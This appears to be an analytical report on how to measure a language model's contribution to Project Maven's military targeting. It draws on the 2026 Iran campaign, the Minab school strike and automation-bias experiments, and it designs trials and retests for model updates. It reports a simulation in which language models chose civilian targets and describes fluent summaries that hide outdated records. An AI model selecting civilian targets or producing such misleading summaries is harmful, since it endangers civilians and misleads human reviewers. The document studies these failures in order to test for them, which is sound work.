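In 2024, Katrina Manson reported for Bloomberg that an Army targeting officer said Maven had raised the number of targets the officer could approve in an hour from 30 to 80, or from one every two minutes to one every 45 seconds. The officer was estimating their own speed, and the programmers in METR's study were wrong about whether AI had made them faster. Even if the officer's estimate is right, the time saved could have come from image recognition, from having everything on one screen, or from less checking.

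According to Bloomberg figures summarised in *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time in tests, while the corps' analysts did so 84% of the time. Maven did worse outside deserts, which dominated its training data. The tests scored Maven and the analysts separately, but in practice analysts use Maven. If their misses are independent, at least one of them would spot about 94% of objects (1 − 0.40 × 0.16). If Maven only spots what analysts would have spotted anyway, the figure stays at 84%.

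The director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which produced Maven's image-recognition models, said the models had helped analysts sort through 40% more imagery in a year, according to Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA’s Whitworth Says*. This is closer to a measurement of uplift, but it concerns image recognition rather than language models, and it doesn't show whether the analysts found more.

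These figures are still useful for measuring a language model's effect because they describe the baseline. If the corps could already hand over a target in under a minute in 2024, a language model can save less than a minute on that step. A large time saving would have to come from slower work, such as reading reports and writing up the case for a strike.

### The claim of a fivefold gain

The one public estimate of the language model's own contribution comes from Manson's 2026 book, *Project Maven*. According to CSIS, an anonymous NGA official told Manson that language models had made targeting five times as fast, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. GZERO Media, also citing Manson, reported that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before language models and 5,000 with them. Both accounts describe a fivefold increase, so they are probably versions of the same claim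 and shouldn't count as separate evidence.

The 5,000 figure is the number of targets Maven could process in a day, not the number struck. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, gave the number of strikes in the Iran war and then wrote that Maven had "accelerated targeting even further to 5,000 in a single day". A reader could take this to mean that American forces once hit 5,000 targets in a day, a rate that would have completed the whole 38-day campaign in less than three days.

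A language model could make targeting five times as fast only if the work it takes over used to fill most of the time. If it does that work instantly:

gain in speed = 1 ÷ (1 − share of the time that the work used to take)

For a fivefold gain, the work the model takes over must have filled 80% of the time, or more if the model takes time to answer or people check what it writes. A source familiar with Claude's military use told CBS News that its main task was sifting through intelligence reports and summarising them. For the official's claim to hold for the whole process, this work must have taken at least 80% of the time that remained after image recognition was introduced.

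A fivefold gain isn't absurd. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Maven's founding director, told an interviewer that before such technology people spent 97% of their time gathering data and only 3% analysing it. But Maven had already put many data sources on one map without a language model, so much of that gathering time had probably been eliminated before Claude was added. A gain that large is easier to believe for a single step, such as searching through reports, than for the whole targeting chain.

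A larger staff could also explain why Maven processed more targets a day. CSIS reports that Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025 and estimates, from Palantir's claims about its growth, that the number later reached roughly 80,000. If the number of people working on targets also quadrupled, a fivefold increase in targets would mean that each person processed only 25% more (5 ÷ 4 = 1.25). Nobody has published how many of the users work on targeting, so the adjustment for staff growth could be much smaller.

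To check the official's claim, an investigator would need to find out:

- what counts as a processed target, and whether the total includes targets that people rejected
- who measured the two rates, in which command and over how many days
- how many people were working each time, with which data sources and which version of the image-recognition software
- how many of the additional targets were valid

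With those answers, the investigator could give matched crews the same set of old intelligence reports, switch the language model on for half of the crews, and see whether their results differ by anything close to fivefold.

Outsiders can't check the anonymous official's figures. Maven has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years and its budget is classified, according to Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book. Kraus admires the book's even-handedness but says officials may sometimes have given Manson a curated view. The anonymous official may have been quoting a careful internal test or a line from a briefing slide. The operational test office has the legal authority to request the records and find out which.

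### What officials say about the Iran campaign

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran and about 13,000 in 38 days. CSIS called the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told a conference that American forces had used Maven to conduct strikes "across the entire battle space" and that AI tools helped people make better decisions faster. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said that advanced AI could do in seconds work that had taken hours or even days.

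People used the language model heavily during the campaign. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reports that classified use of Maven rose by 89% from one month to the next, and that peak daily use measured in tokens rose by 4,425%, or about 45-fold. Tokens are the small pieces of text that language models read and write, so the token figure measures use of the language model specifically, unlike a count of strikes.

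At one point, Maven use reached about 20 billion tokens a day. Even on a day with 1,000 strikes, that would be 20 million tokens per strike, far more than anyone would need to plan one. Much of it must have been for other work, or for automated agents that read long documents repeatedly. Croxton reports that people also use Maven for logistics, force readiness and budgeting. When Breaking Defense asked what this use had produced, the Pentagon declined to give specific examples from the war.

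Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*, found a similar gap across the whole department. Officials could report how fast AI use was growing, but it was unclear whether the work was any good.

The comparisons with earlier wars don't agree. If 1,000 targets a day was ten times what was possible before Maven, the earlier limit was about 100 a day. Yet Kane and Chaudhry describe that pace as more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If they mean a little more than double, American forces were hitting nearly 500 targets a day in 2003, without Maven. Perhaps the lower limit applies only to targets that staff find and develop during the fighting, while the 2003 total includes targets from lists prepared beforehand. In that case, the tenfold figure shouldn't be compared with the first day in Iran unless very few of that day's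 targets came from such lists.

It isn't clear what the 13,000 are. Stanley called them targets, Breaking Defense called them airstrikes, and Kane and Chaudhry called them strikes. One target can take several strikes, and one large base can contain dozens of targets.

### Other explanations for the number of strikes

In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson told Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment that she thought the total had reached about 6,000 within ten days. Combined with the official figures, her estimate gives a rough idea of how the pace changed.

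| Days of the campaign | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2–10 | About 5,000 | 560 |
| 11–38 | About 7,000 | 250 |

She was speaking from memory, so the last two rows are approximate, but the average after the first day was only about 320 strikes a day, whatever the day-ten total was. Maven presumably didn't get slower. If its speed had limited the campaign, the strikes should have continued at about 1,000 a day. Something else must have reduced the pace, such as a shortage of worthwhile targets or munitions, or a decision by commanders.

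The first day's total is also no higher than what Maven could reportedly process before it had a language model, so the number of strikes alone isn't evidence that Claude was needed. Claude may still have been needed, because staff process many targets that nobody strikes.

Target lists prepared before the war could explain much of the first day's total. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that the 13,000 targets included more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial ones. Factories don't move, so planners could have chosen many of the industrial targets months or years earlier. Manson thinks some of the targets were new or moving, and that Maven helped with these. But she told Justin Hendrix in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026) that the first day's total "doesn't have to be because of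 AI".

The number of strikes also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are within range and how many targets each aircraft can hit per flight. A staff working at the same speed could order twice as many strikes if it had twice as many bombers and enough targets ready. Anyone comparing Iran with Iraq in 2003 would have to allow for these factors before attributing any of the difference in strikes to software.

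Weak air defences also help, because aircraft can fly closer to their targets, carry cheaper bombs and return more often. If American forces destroyed much of Iran's air defence early on, later strikes should have been easier. That may explain how they kept up hundreds of strikes a day after using so many of their best munitions, though it can't explain why the pace fell.

The rest of Maven would have existed without Claude. Manson told Bateman that language models were speeding up the processes that allow a quick decision, not finding the targets through image recognition.

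The later weeks are probably a better place to look for Claude's contribution than the first day. Once staff had used up the prepared lists, they had to develop new targets from incoming reports, which involves the kind of reading Claude was there to do. Without it, they might have managed only 150 targets a day instead of 250, or still have reached 250.

### Strikes and their effects

A strike can hit an empty building, a decoy, an abandoned launcher or something the enemy repairs within a week. The total of 13,000 counts all of these equally, and the breakdown by type shows what American forces aimed at but not what stopped working. Measuring the effect on air defences would require finding out how many radars stopped transmitting and for how long. For industrial targets, it would require estimating lost production.

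The military routinely examines strike damage, so classified estimates of many of these effects probably exist. An independent reviewer should check them, as GAO did with claims about the 1991 Gulf War.

Officials and journalists also disagree about how many of the targets were valid. The Arms Control Association reports that the White House called all of them legitimate military targets, while The New York Times and others reported visible destruction of civilian facilities. A count of strikes includes mistaken strikes as well as correct ones.

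Commanders usually strike the most important targets first, so the 13,000th target was probably worth much less than the first. If a language model let them go further down the list, it could have greatly increased the number of strikes while adding little to the effect on Iran. Bateman made a related point when he told Manson that the Pentagon had let itself be "seduced" in past wars by numbers such as body counts.

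### Could the replacement of Claude serve as an experiment?

In a natural experiment, events outside the researchers' control change one thing for some people and not for others, much as a trial would. The Pentagon's removal of Claude during 2026 looks like a promising one because it resulted from a dispute over contract terms. If units had instead kept or dropped Claude based on how well it worked, the comparison would have been biased.

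The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February. In mid-March, while Claude was still in use in the Iran campaign, Stanley said it would take more than a month even to start the transition, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). On 1 May the Pentagon increased the number of AI companies cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. Emil Michael told Vincent and other reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models by 10 September, months after Maven had switched.

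The Pentagon missed its target of removing all of Anthropic's tools by the end of August because Claude was built into several systems, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean summary of the BBC's reporting. On 5 October, the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using the tools, in an article that Prensa Libre also published as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026).

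On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's ban on Anthropic (Federal Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Vincent (2026), in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*, reported on 21 October that a bipartisan group of former officials had asked the court to reconsider its ruling.

For most units, comparing results from before and after the change would only show the difference between two language models. To measure what either model added to Maven, researchers also need results from people who worked without any language model.

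Some Marines may have done so. The colonel who told Rozouvan and Barton that the Marines would not use Claude was speaking on 20 March, and no other company's model was cleared for the most highly classified networks until 1 May. If the Marines had been using Claude and stopped in March, they may have had about six weeks of Maven with no language model, while other units kept Claude for at least part of that time. Researchers could compare how each group's results changed:

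effect of losing Claude = change in units that lost it − change in units that kept it

Suppose the Marines took 50 minutes to prepare a case for a target in February and 58 minutes in April, while similar Army units went from 50 to 52. Losing Claude would have added 6 minutes (8 − 2). Subtracting the Army's 2 minutes removes the effect of anything that slowed both groups equally, such as a network fault.

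This method assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount if both had kept Claude. That is doubtful here, because only some of the units were fighting a war. The colonel was also describing a policy, and it isn't public how much the Marines had used Claude or what they used instead. Some may have turned to unclassified chatbots.

Comparing Claude with its replacements is harder than it looks, because so much else changed at about the same time.

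| What else changed | How it could mislead |
|---|---|
| The air campaign ended before the Pentagon expected to start replacing Claude in Maven | Staff had fewer urgent cases afterwards, so they may have been slower but more careful |
| Some of the replacements were newer models | Claude would be competing with models from a later date, not just from another company |
| Users had to learn a new model | Results could get worse for a few weeks and then recover |
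| Engineers had to rebuild workflows | A badly rebuilt workflow could make a good model look poor |
| Maven gained users and replaced older systems | Its results could change even if the language model made no difference |

Scientific American points out that every AI model fails in its own ways. People who had learned to catch Claude's mistakes would need time to learn what to look for in another model's answers. Researchers should therefore measure performance for several months after a change of model and report the first few weeks separately.

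Comparing the two periods would require records of each case, showing when it entered and left each step, which unit handled it, how many people were on shift, and which model and version they used, if any. Maven passes cases from one person to the next electronically, so it has probably recorded many of these times already. Measuring accuracy would take more work. Independent analysts could score a random sample of cases from each period against later intelligence, without knowing which model, if any, was used.

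Researchers could reduce the problem of the war ending by studying work that continues in peacetime, such as daily intelligence summaries or requests to share information with allies. They could also use the dates on which each unit switched models. If units switched in different weeks and each unit's results changed shortly after its own switch, the new model would be a more likely cause than something that affected every unit at once. But the Pentagon probably moved the simplest systems first, so the units that switched early may not have been typical.

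None of this data is public, and the Department of Defense declined to discuss the specifics of the transition with Scientific American. The department can no longer easily repeat old cases with Claude, but it could use another model to measure what a language model adds to Maven. It now has several to choose from, and Palantir says its software works with any of them. The department could randomly assign models to units each month and include some months with no model.

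## How could a language model make targeting worse, and would a test reveal it?

A language model can reduce the total number of mistakes while making the worst ones more common. Suppose that in every 10,000 cases a crew used to misidentify 50 vehicles and approve a strike on one school. With a model, the crew misidentifies 10 vehicles and approves strikes on two schools. The crew's error rate has fallen from 51 in 10,000 to 12, but most people would say its work had got worse.

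### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a missile hit a girls' primary school in Minab, next to a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Published counts give at least 168 dead, most of them children. By 11 March, a preliminary American inquiry had found a "targeting error" by US forces, according to Turse (2026, *Pentagon Report*). In July, the Associated Press (2026) reported that the administration had not directly accepted blame or released its findings, and senators demanded their release (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In mid-October, the Pentagon still planned to withhold its report until after the November elections, according to Common Dreams (2026, *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids*).

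The best-supported explanation is outdated data. The school building had once belonged to the naval compound. Satellite images show separate entrances by early 2016 and a play area by 2017, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). An American analyst flagged the change in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the others, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder. Three sources told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. The Pentagon's target-development software displayed those warnings, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

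None of these accounts shows that a language model contributed to the mistake. Livingstone (2026) reported in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* that lawmakers had asked whether Maven identified the school as a target. The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators had examined whether AI was to blame, and that Claude did not directly create targets but worked with Maven to identify points of interest. The Decoder, however, wrote that Claude had suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Sources quoted in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people, and the site probably came from a target list the military had built up over decades. If so, a language model probably didn't pick out the school, but staff could still have used one to summarise its file or rank it against other targets.

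Maven's records might settle the question. An investigator would check whether anyone asked the model about the site, which documents the model received, and whether its answer gave the dates of those documents.

Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that asking whether AI mistook the school at Minab for a military target is too narrow, because AI can amplify an intelligence failure it did not create. This argument is about how such systems work and doesn't show what happened at Minab, but it is a good reason to test the whole process, including what people do with a warning.

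### Summaries that hide old or missing data

Van Roo's essay on Maven describes what he calls the fluency trap. An ordinary database screen shows that a field is empty, or that a record listing a building as a barracks was last checked in 2013. A language model can turn the same records into a confident paragraph that leaves out the date, so the reader believes the building is still a barracks. Every sentence may still match a record, so a scorer who checks the paragraph against the file would find no errors. Van Roo doesn't know whether this happened at Minab.

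Testers can plant outdated records. In 100 files, for example, an old entry might list a building as military while a newer image or note shows that it has become a school. Testers mix these with files whose records are current and give the same set to crews with and without the model. They then count how often the summary mentions the record's age, how often the crew rechecks the record, and how often it removes the target.

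Testers who count only the warnings would miss the failure CNN's sources described, in which the warnings appeared and people overrode them. Testers also need to count false alarms. A model that flags every record more than a month old will catch all 100 planted ones, but crews will soon stop reading its flags.

The analyst's 2019 note suggests another version of the test. Testers could put the correction in a separate system and compare results when the model can and can't search that system. When the model can search it, the crews without a model should be able to search it too.

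To test how a model handles missing data, testers can ask it about a building that has no records and count how often it responds that it has no information. Kane and Chaudhry cite a benchmark called HalluLens, in which leading models made up answers about things that don't exist up to 94% of the time. The method is easy to copy, but that figure is the worst score on questions designed to provoke made-up answers, so it is a poor guide to how often a current model would make something up about a real target file.

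### Deferring to the machine

Air-defence crews have shown automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation when other evidence should have raised doubt. They have also made the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, by rejecting a machine's advice when it deserved trust.

In 2003, Patriot batteries were involved in two friendly-fire accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute them partly to failures in the automatic tracking and in the equipment that distinguishes friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. An error in the automated aid set off a series of human and machine failures. Established practice favoured the automatic settings, which made crews less likely to challenge a wrong classification. By contrast, according to *What is Human in Judgment?*, the combat system on the *Vincennes* in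 1988 correctly identified an Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected its output.

The Patriot crews followed their organisation's habits as well as their own judgment. A test of automation bias should therefore use the unit's real procedures, because a rule requiring operators to trust the software could cause the same accidents even if no operator was biased.

Horowitz and Kahn ran an experiment on automation bias with 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. In the task, which West Point cadets later repeated, participants judged from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile, then decided whether to change their answer after advice from a supposed AI algorithm or human analyst. They had five practice rounds, then 7 or 10 seconds for each aircraft.

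Participants changed their answer 23% of the time. Those who knew least about AI had a 20% chance of changing it after advice from the algorithm. The chance was 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this. People who had identified every practice aircraft correctly were less likely to follow the algorithm than people who had identified none (18% against more than 25%).

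But changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake. About half the recommendations were right, and participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of 5 during practice, barely better than guessing. Someone who can't tell the aircraft apart would be right about as often by following the advice as by guessing. The experiment is better evidence about who relies on AI than about how many errors that reliance causes.

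In the newer West Point experiment, Kahn, Horowitz, and Laura Resnick Samotin measured errors more directly. They used the easier rounds, in which a careful person could see the right answer, to compare 236 cadets with 702 young, university-educated people from the earlier survey.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice, out of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
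| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch on correct AI advice, out of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. Their training may be the reason, but they also volunteered for the study and took the test in 2025, three years after the public. The researchers describe the last row as algorithm aversion, but based on the number of rounds, it seems to include people whose first answer already agreed with the AI and who had no reason to switch.

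Both experiments probably understate how much a crew would defer to a good language model, because the advice was wrong about half the time and was only a short label with no supporting argument. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Kane and Chaudhry also worry that articulate recommendations with precise coordinates will encourage deference.

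A more accurate model can therefore lead to more mistakes. If a model is wrong in 10% of cases and the crew catches 80% of those errors, 2% of cases end in a mistake. If a better model is wrong in 5% of cases but the crew checks less carefully and catches only half of the errors, 2.5% of cases end in a mistake.

This makes deference hard to test. Testers could secretly replace some of the model's summaries with wrong ones, but if they replace a third of the summaries, the crews will learn to check everything. The planted errors have to be about as rare as the model's own, so the test must include many days of ordinary work between one planted error and the next.

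Testers should also use the screens crews will use in service. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data using suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. A targeting screen that needs one click to accept a recommendation and a written explanation to reject it could have the same effect.

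### Protected sites

The most important cases to plant in a test are schools, hospitals and other protected sites. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested how three language models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1, chose targets in 90 simulated international crises with no human users. All three chose some civilian targets, at rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. LLaMA chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90. The average number of simulated civilian casualties that the models accepted rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

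Armed forces would no longer choose these models, and playing a whole government is a different task from summarising reports for a targeting cell. Drinkall's measures are more useful than the scores because they include the highest civilian toll a model accepted as well as the average, which alone could hide a single catastrophic choice among many cautious ones.

In a test with real crews, testers would mix protected sites, such as schools, in with lawful targets. Some should appear on the official list of protected places, while others should be recognisable only from a recent image or a line in a long report. Testers would count how many protected sites the model recommends and how many of those the crew then approves. They would also count the lawful targets the crew rejects, because a crew could avoid approving protected sites by rejecting everything.

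### The same mistake many times

Crews that share a language model may all misread the same file. In an invented example, many crews each assess the same 50 sites. Without a model, each crew has a 5% chance of misjudging any site, independently of the other crews. With a model, all crews judge 48 sites correctly, but 80% of crews misjudge the other two because the model's summaries of those sites are misleading.

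| | Without model | With model |
|---|---|---|
| Average mistakes per crew | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| Sites that two crews checking each other would both misjudge, on average | 0.125 | 1.28 |

The model has cut the average number of mistakes by about a third, but mistakes that a second crew fails to catch have become ten times as common. Van Roo also recommends measuring whether a model's errors are correlated.

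To find shared mistakes, testers need to give the same files to many crews and count the errors for each site as well as for each crew. If every crew received different files, testers would see only that the average had improved. However, engineers may be able to correct all the shared mistakes at once after somebody notices the first.

### Less time to check each target

If a language model helps staff nominate more targets and the number of reviewers stays the same, reviewers have less time for each target. The invented figures below are for a model that also makes the nominations more accurate.

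| In one hour | Without model | With model |
|---|---|---|
| Targets nominated | 20 | 80 |
| Share that are invalid | 5% | 2.5% |
| Review time for each | 3 minutes | 45 seconds |
| Share of invalid targets that the reviewer catches | 90% | 60% |
| Invalid targets approved | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The nominations are twice as accurate, but eight times as many invalid targets get through. Invalid targets that get through have also doubled as a share of all nominations, from 0.5% to 1%.

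The 45 seconds is realistic, since the officer who reported approving 80 targets an hour with Maven spent that long on each. The fall from 90% to 60% is a guess, and nobody has published the real figure. Horowitz and Kahn's experiment provides some indirect evidence that pressure makes people rely more on a machine. Participants changed their answer after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds also hid more of the aircraft, so time pressure may explain only part of the difference. If CNN's sources are right, haste also contributed to the strike on Minab.

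A good summary could also make a short review as thorough as a long one used to be. Testers can check whether it does by randomly assigning crews 20, 40 or 80 cases an hour, with and without the model, and plotting the share of planted errors they miss. Setting the hourly workload is better than setting a time limit for each case, because it lets crews decide which cases to rush, as they would in a war. The plot would also help a commander limit how many targets one person may approve in an hour.

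### How many trials would reveal a rare error?

Suppose a crew using a language model gets through 300 trials without approving a strike on a protected site. The true rate of such errors could still be about 1%, because a crew that makes the error 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of avoiding it in 300 independent trials (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). In general, after n trials with no failures:

highest plausible failure rate (95% confidence) ≈ 3 ÷ n

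| Trials with no failures | Failure rate could still be | Errors at that rate in 13,000 strikes |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 130 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 13 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1.3 |

The last column uses the number of targets that American forces reported striking in Iran. The true number of errors could be far lower, even zero, but 300 error-free trials can't establish that.

The trials also have to be independent. If 300 crews all review the same file, the testers learn a lot about that file and very little about the model's other mistakes.

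Comparing crews with and without the model takes even more trials. Suppose the model doubles the rate of a serious error from 0.5% to 1%. With the 5% significance level and 80% power used for the planning trial, each group needs:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.005 × 0.995 + 0.01 × 0.99) ÷ 0.005² ≈ 4,700 cases

Testers can keep the test to a manageable size by planting difficult cases. Suppose the serious errors happen only when a file contains an outdated record, and 5% of real files do. Crews must then be missing 10% of the outdated records without the model and 20% with it. If every case being compared contains an outdated record, about 200 cases per group are enough to detect the difference. Testers also have to mix in ordinary files so that crews don't come to expect a planted error. This adds work, but the ordinary files don't need to be scored as carefully.

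To convert the result into a real-world error rate, testers need to know how common outdated records are, which they could estimate by, for example, rechecking a random sample of real target files. Planted cases also reveal only the kinds of error that testers thought of.

Testers can look for other kinds by running the model alone on tens of thousands of old files whose facts they know, then giving crews the files it got wrong. This is much cheaper than using crews for the whole search. But a trial using only those files would be unfair to the model, so testers should add files that crews got wrong without a model.

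### Mistakes that crews make without a model

People made terrible targeting mistakes before they had language models. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) cites the 2015 American strike on the hospital in Kunduz and another American strike in Afghanistan, in August 2021, that killed 10 civilians, seven of them children, after the military misidentified its target. If Semafor's sources are right, the mistake at Minab was also made by people.

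A test should count the errors a language model prevents as well as those it contributes to. A model that contributes to two serious mistakes a year still reduces harm if it prevents five equally serious ones. The crews without a model must therefore face the same planted cases, and testers must report what each group missed.

They should also report each kind of case separately, because a model may help with one and hurt with another.

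| Planted problem (invented) | Missed without model | Missed with model |
|---|---|---|
| Old date in a database field | 4% | 12% |
| Correction deep in a long report | 40% | 15% |

If the test contains equal numbers of each kind of problem, the model cuts the share that crews miss from 22% to 13.5%. If nine out of ten real problems are old dates, it raises the share from 7.6% to 12.3%. The same results could therefore mean that the model helps or that it hurts, depending on how often each kind of problem occurs in real files.

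Testers could base one of the planted cases on Minab. They could rebuild the file as it stood in February 2026, with the old classification, the warning to recheck it and, in a separate system, the analyst's note. They could then change the names so that nobody recognises the case. A model that can search both systems might find the note that people missed, but it might also summarise the old classification so fluently that crews don't look any further.

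## Can independent testing keep pace with models that change every few months?

When a missile passes an operational test, the Pentagon can buy near-identical copies for years, so the result stays useful. But AI companies replace their language models every few months. If a full trial takes six months to plan, run and analyse, crews may be using a different model by the time the testers publish.

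A test result applies to one combination of four things:

- the model version (a company can alter a model that it hosts without changing the name)
- the prompt, meaning the standing instructions that engineers give the model
- the data connections, which determine what the model can search
- the crew, including its training and habits

Changing the model, the prompt or the data connections can change the result. A platform with three models, four prompts and two sets of data connections has 24 combinations, before counting differences between crews. The planning trial described earlier needed 146 crews to test one combination.

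The baseline doesn't involve the model, so testers can reuse it after a model update unless the crews, procedures or platform have changed. They can run one full trial to measure the uplift, then use much quicker tests to check that it remains after each update.

### Retesting an update

Testers first assemble a fixed set of missions, for example 900 case files whose correct answers they know. Most are ordinary, but some contain planted problems such as outdated records. The company never sees the files, because it could tune its model to them.

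The old and new versions then work through the same files. Finding "no significant difference" isn't enough to approve the new version, because a test with few files would rarely find a difference even if the new version were much worse. A non-inferiority test instead requires evidence that the new version is no worse than the old one by more than a stated margin. With a margin of 3 points, the new version passes if:

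new score − old score − margin of error > −3 points

The table shows three possible outcomes with 900 files.

| Old errors fixed (invented) | New errors made | Change in score | 95% confidence interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 45 | 0 | −2.1 to +2.1 | Pass |
| 37 | 53 | −1.8 | −3.8 to +0.3 | Fail |
| 70 | 20 | +5.6 | +3.5 to +7.6 | Pass |

In the middle row, an ordinary significance test would find no significant difference, but the new version could be almost 4 points worse.

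The number of files depends on the margin and on how often only one of the two versions is right. If that happens on 10% of files, giving an equally good version an 80% chance of passing takes:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.1 ÷ 0.03² ≈ 870 files

Small losses can also build up over several updates. In this test, a version that is truly 1 point worse would pass nearly half the time, and five such updates would add up to a 5-point loss. Testers should therefore compare each new version with both its immediate predecessor and the version from the full trial. That requires the Pentagon to keep the old version's answers, because the company may have withdrawn the model.

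Somebody should also examine every protected site that the old version flagged and the new one missed, however good the average looks.

Testing a new version could take about a week. The software can run the files in hours. If two people score each answer and each spends five minutes on it, the scoring takes 150 hours, or about a week for four people.

The files test only the model, and a better model can lead crews to check less carefully. Ten crews could spend a few days planning with both versions. That is too few to detect a small change, but the trial could reveal that a new layout confuses crews or that they have stopped opening the original documents.

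The new version then goes to a few units before the rest, while engineers keep the old one ready. Analysts score a random sample of real cases each week. Suppose they check 200 cases and normally find mistakes in 2%, or about 4. At that rate, ten or more mistakes would occur in fewer than one week in a hundred, so ten is a reasonable trigger for an investigation. If the true error rate doubled to 4%, analysts using this trigger would take three or four weeks on average to detect the change. Running a few shifts without any model would also show whether the baseline has changed.

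Testers can match the size of the retest to the change.

| What changed | Suggested retest |
|---|---|
| Wording of a prompt | Fixed files |
| New data source | Fixed files, plus new ones that test the source |
| New version of the same model | Fixed files, short crew trial and gradual release |
| New task, new company's model, or power to act without approval | Full trial |
| Failed retest, or a serious error in use | Return to the old version, investigate, then decide on a full trial |

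### What the Pentagon's guidance asks for

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational tests of AI-enabled systems, requires testing to keep up with changes to the model and continue after troops start using it. Testers must keep a set of test data that developers never see, and examine how the model works with its crew and the rest of the system. They must also support monitoring and the ability to return to an earlier version. Programme managers must decide in advance what will trigger another test.

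The manual also calls for testers to evaluate how the model contributes to operational effectiveness. This is close to measuring marginal uplift, but the manual doesn't require a comparison with crews who lack the model.

The manual does not apply to generative AI, which includes language models. The Pentagon plans to update it when test methods for such systems mature. Testers can still use its procedures, and the general rules for operational testing remain in force, but nobody has to follow the manual when adding a language model to a targeting system.

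Testers may also struggle to get the information the manual calls for, such as a developer's training data and the model's internal parameters. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post about a later audit, reports an Air Force complaint that companies' proprietary models lacked transparency. A retest on fixed files avoids much of this problem because it scores only the model's answers. Training data would still help testers check whether the model had been trained on a scenario.

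The U.S. Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook for developmental testers warns that frequent changes make it harder to generalise from any one test, and describes generative AI testing as "still in its infancy". It recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately, because good results under two conditions don't guarantee good results under the conditions between them. Testers can look for the worst cases by using each result to choose a harder next test. For a language model, they could run the fixed files and also spend a few days trying to make each new version fail.

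### Thirty days to deploy a new model

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for the Pentagon to deploy new frontier models within 30 days of their release. It also created a board that can waive test requirements not set by statute. A presidential memorandum in June 2026 called for rapid deployment too.

Thirty days is enough for the retest described above, especially if companies give testers access before release, but it is too short for a full trial. The board can't waive the laws on operational testing, but those laws mainly cover major programmes and the decision to begin full production, so they wouldn't necessarily apply each time Maven receives a new language model. Requirements for retesting and monitoring mostly come from the Pentagon's own manuals, so the board could probably waive them.

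The strategy could also help testers. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026), the strategy directs the department to use metrics that assess how new AI capabilities affect the mission. If the department collected those metrics with and without the model, it would measure uplift.

### Cuts to the operational test office

The Pentagon office that could check such measurements is now much smaller. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to drop any work that was redundant or not required by law. His memorandum, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), limited the office to 30 civilian posts and 15 military staff and ended its contractor support within a week.

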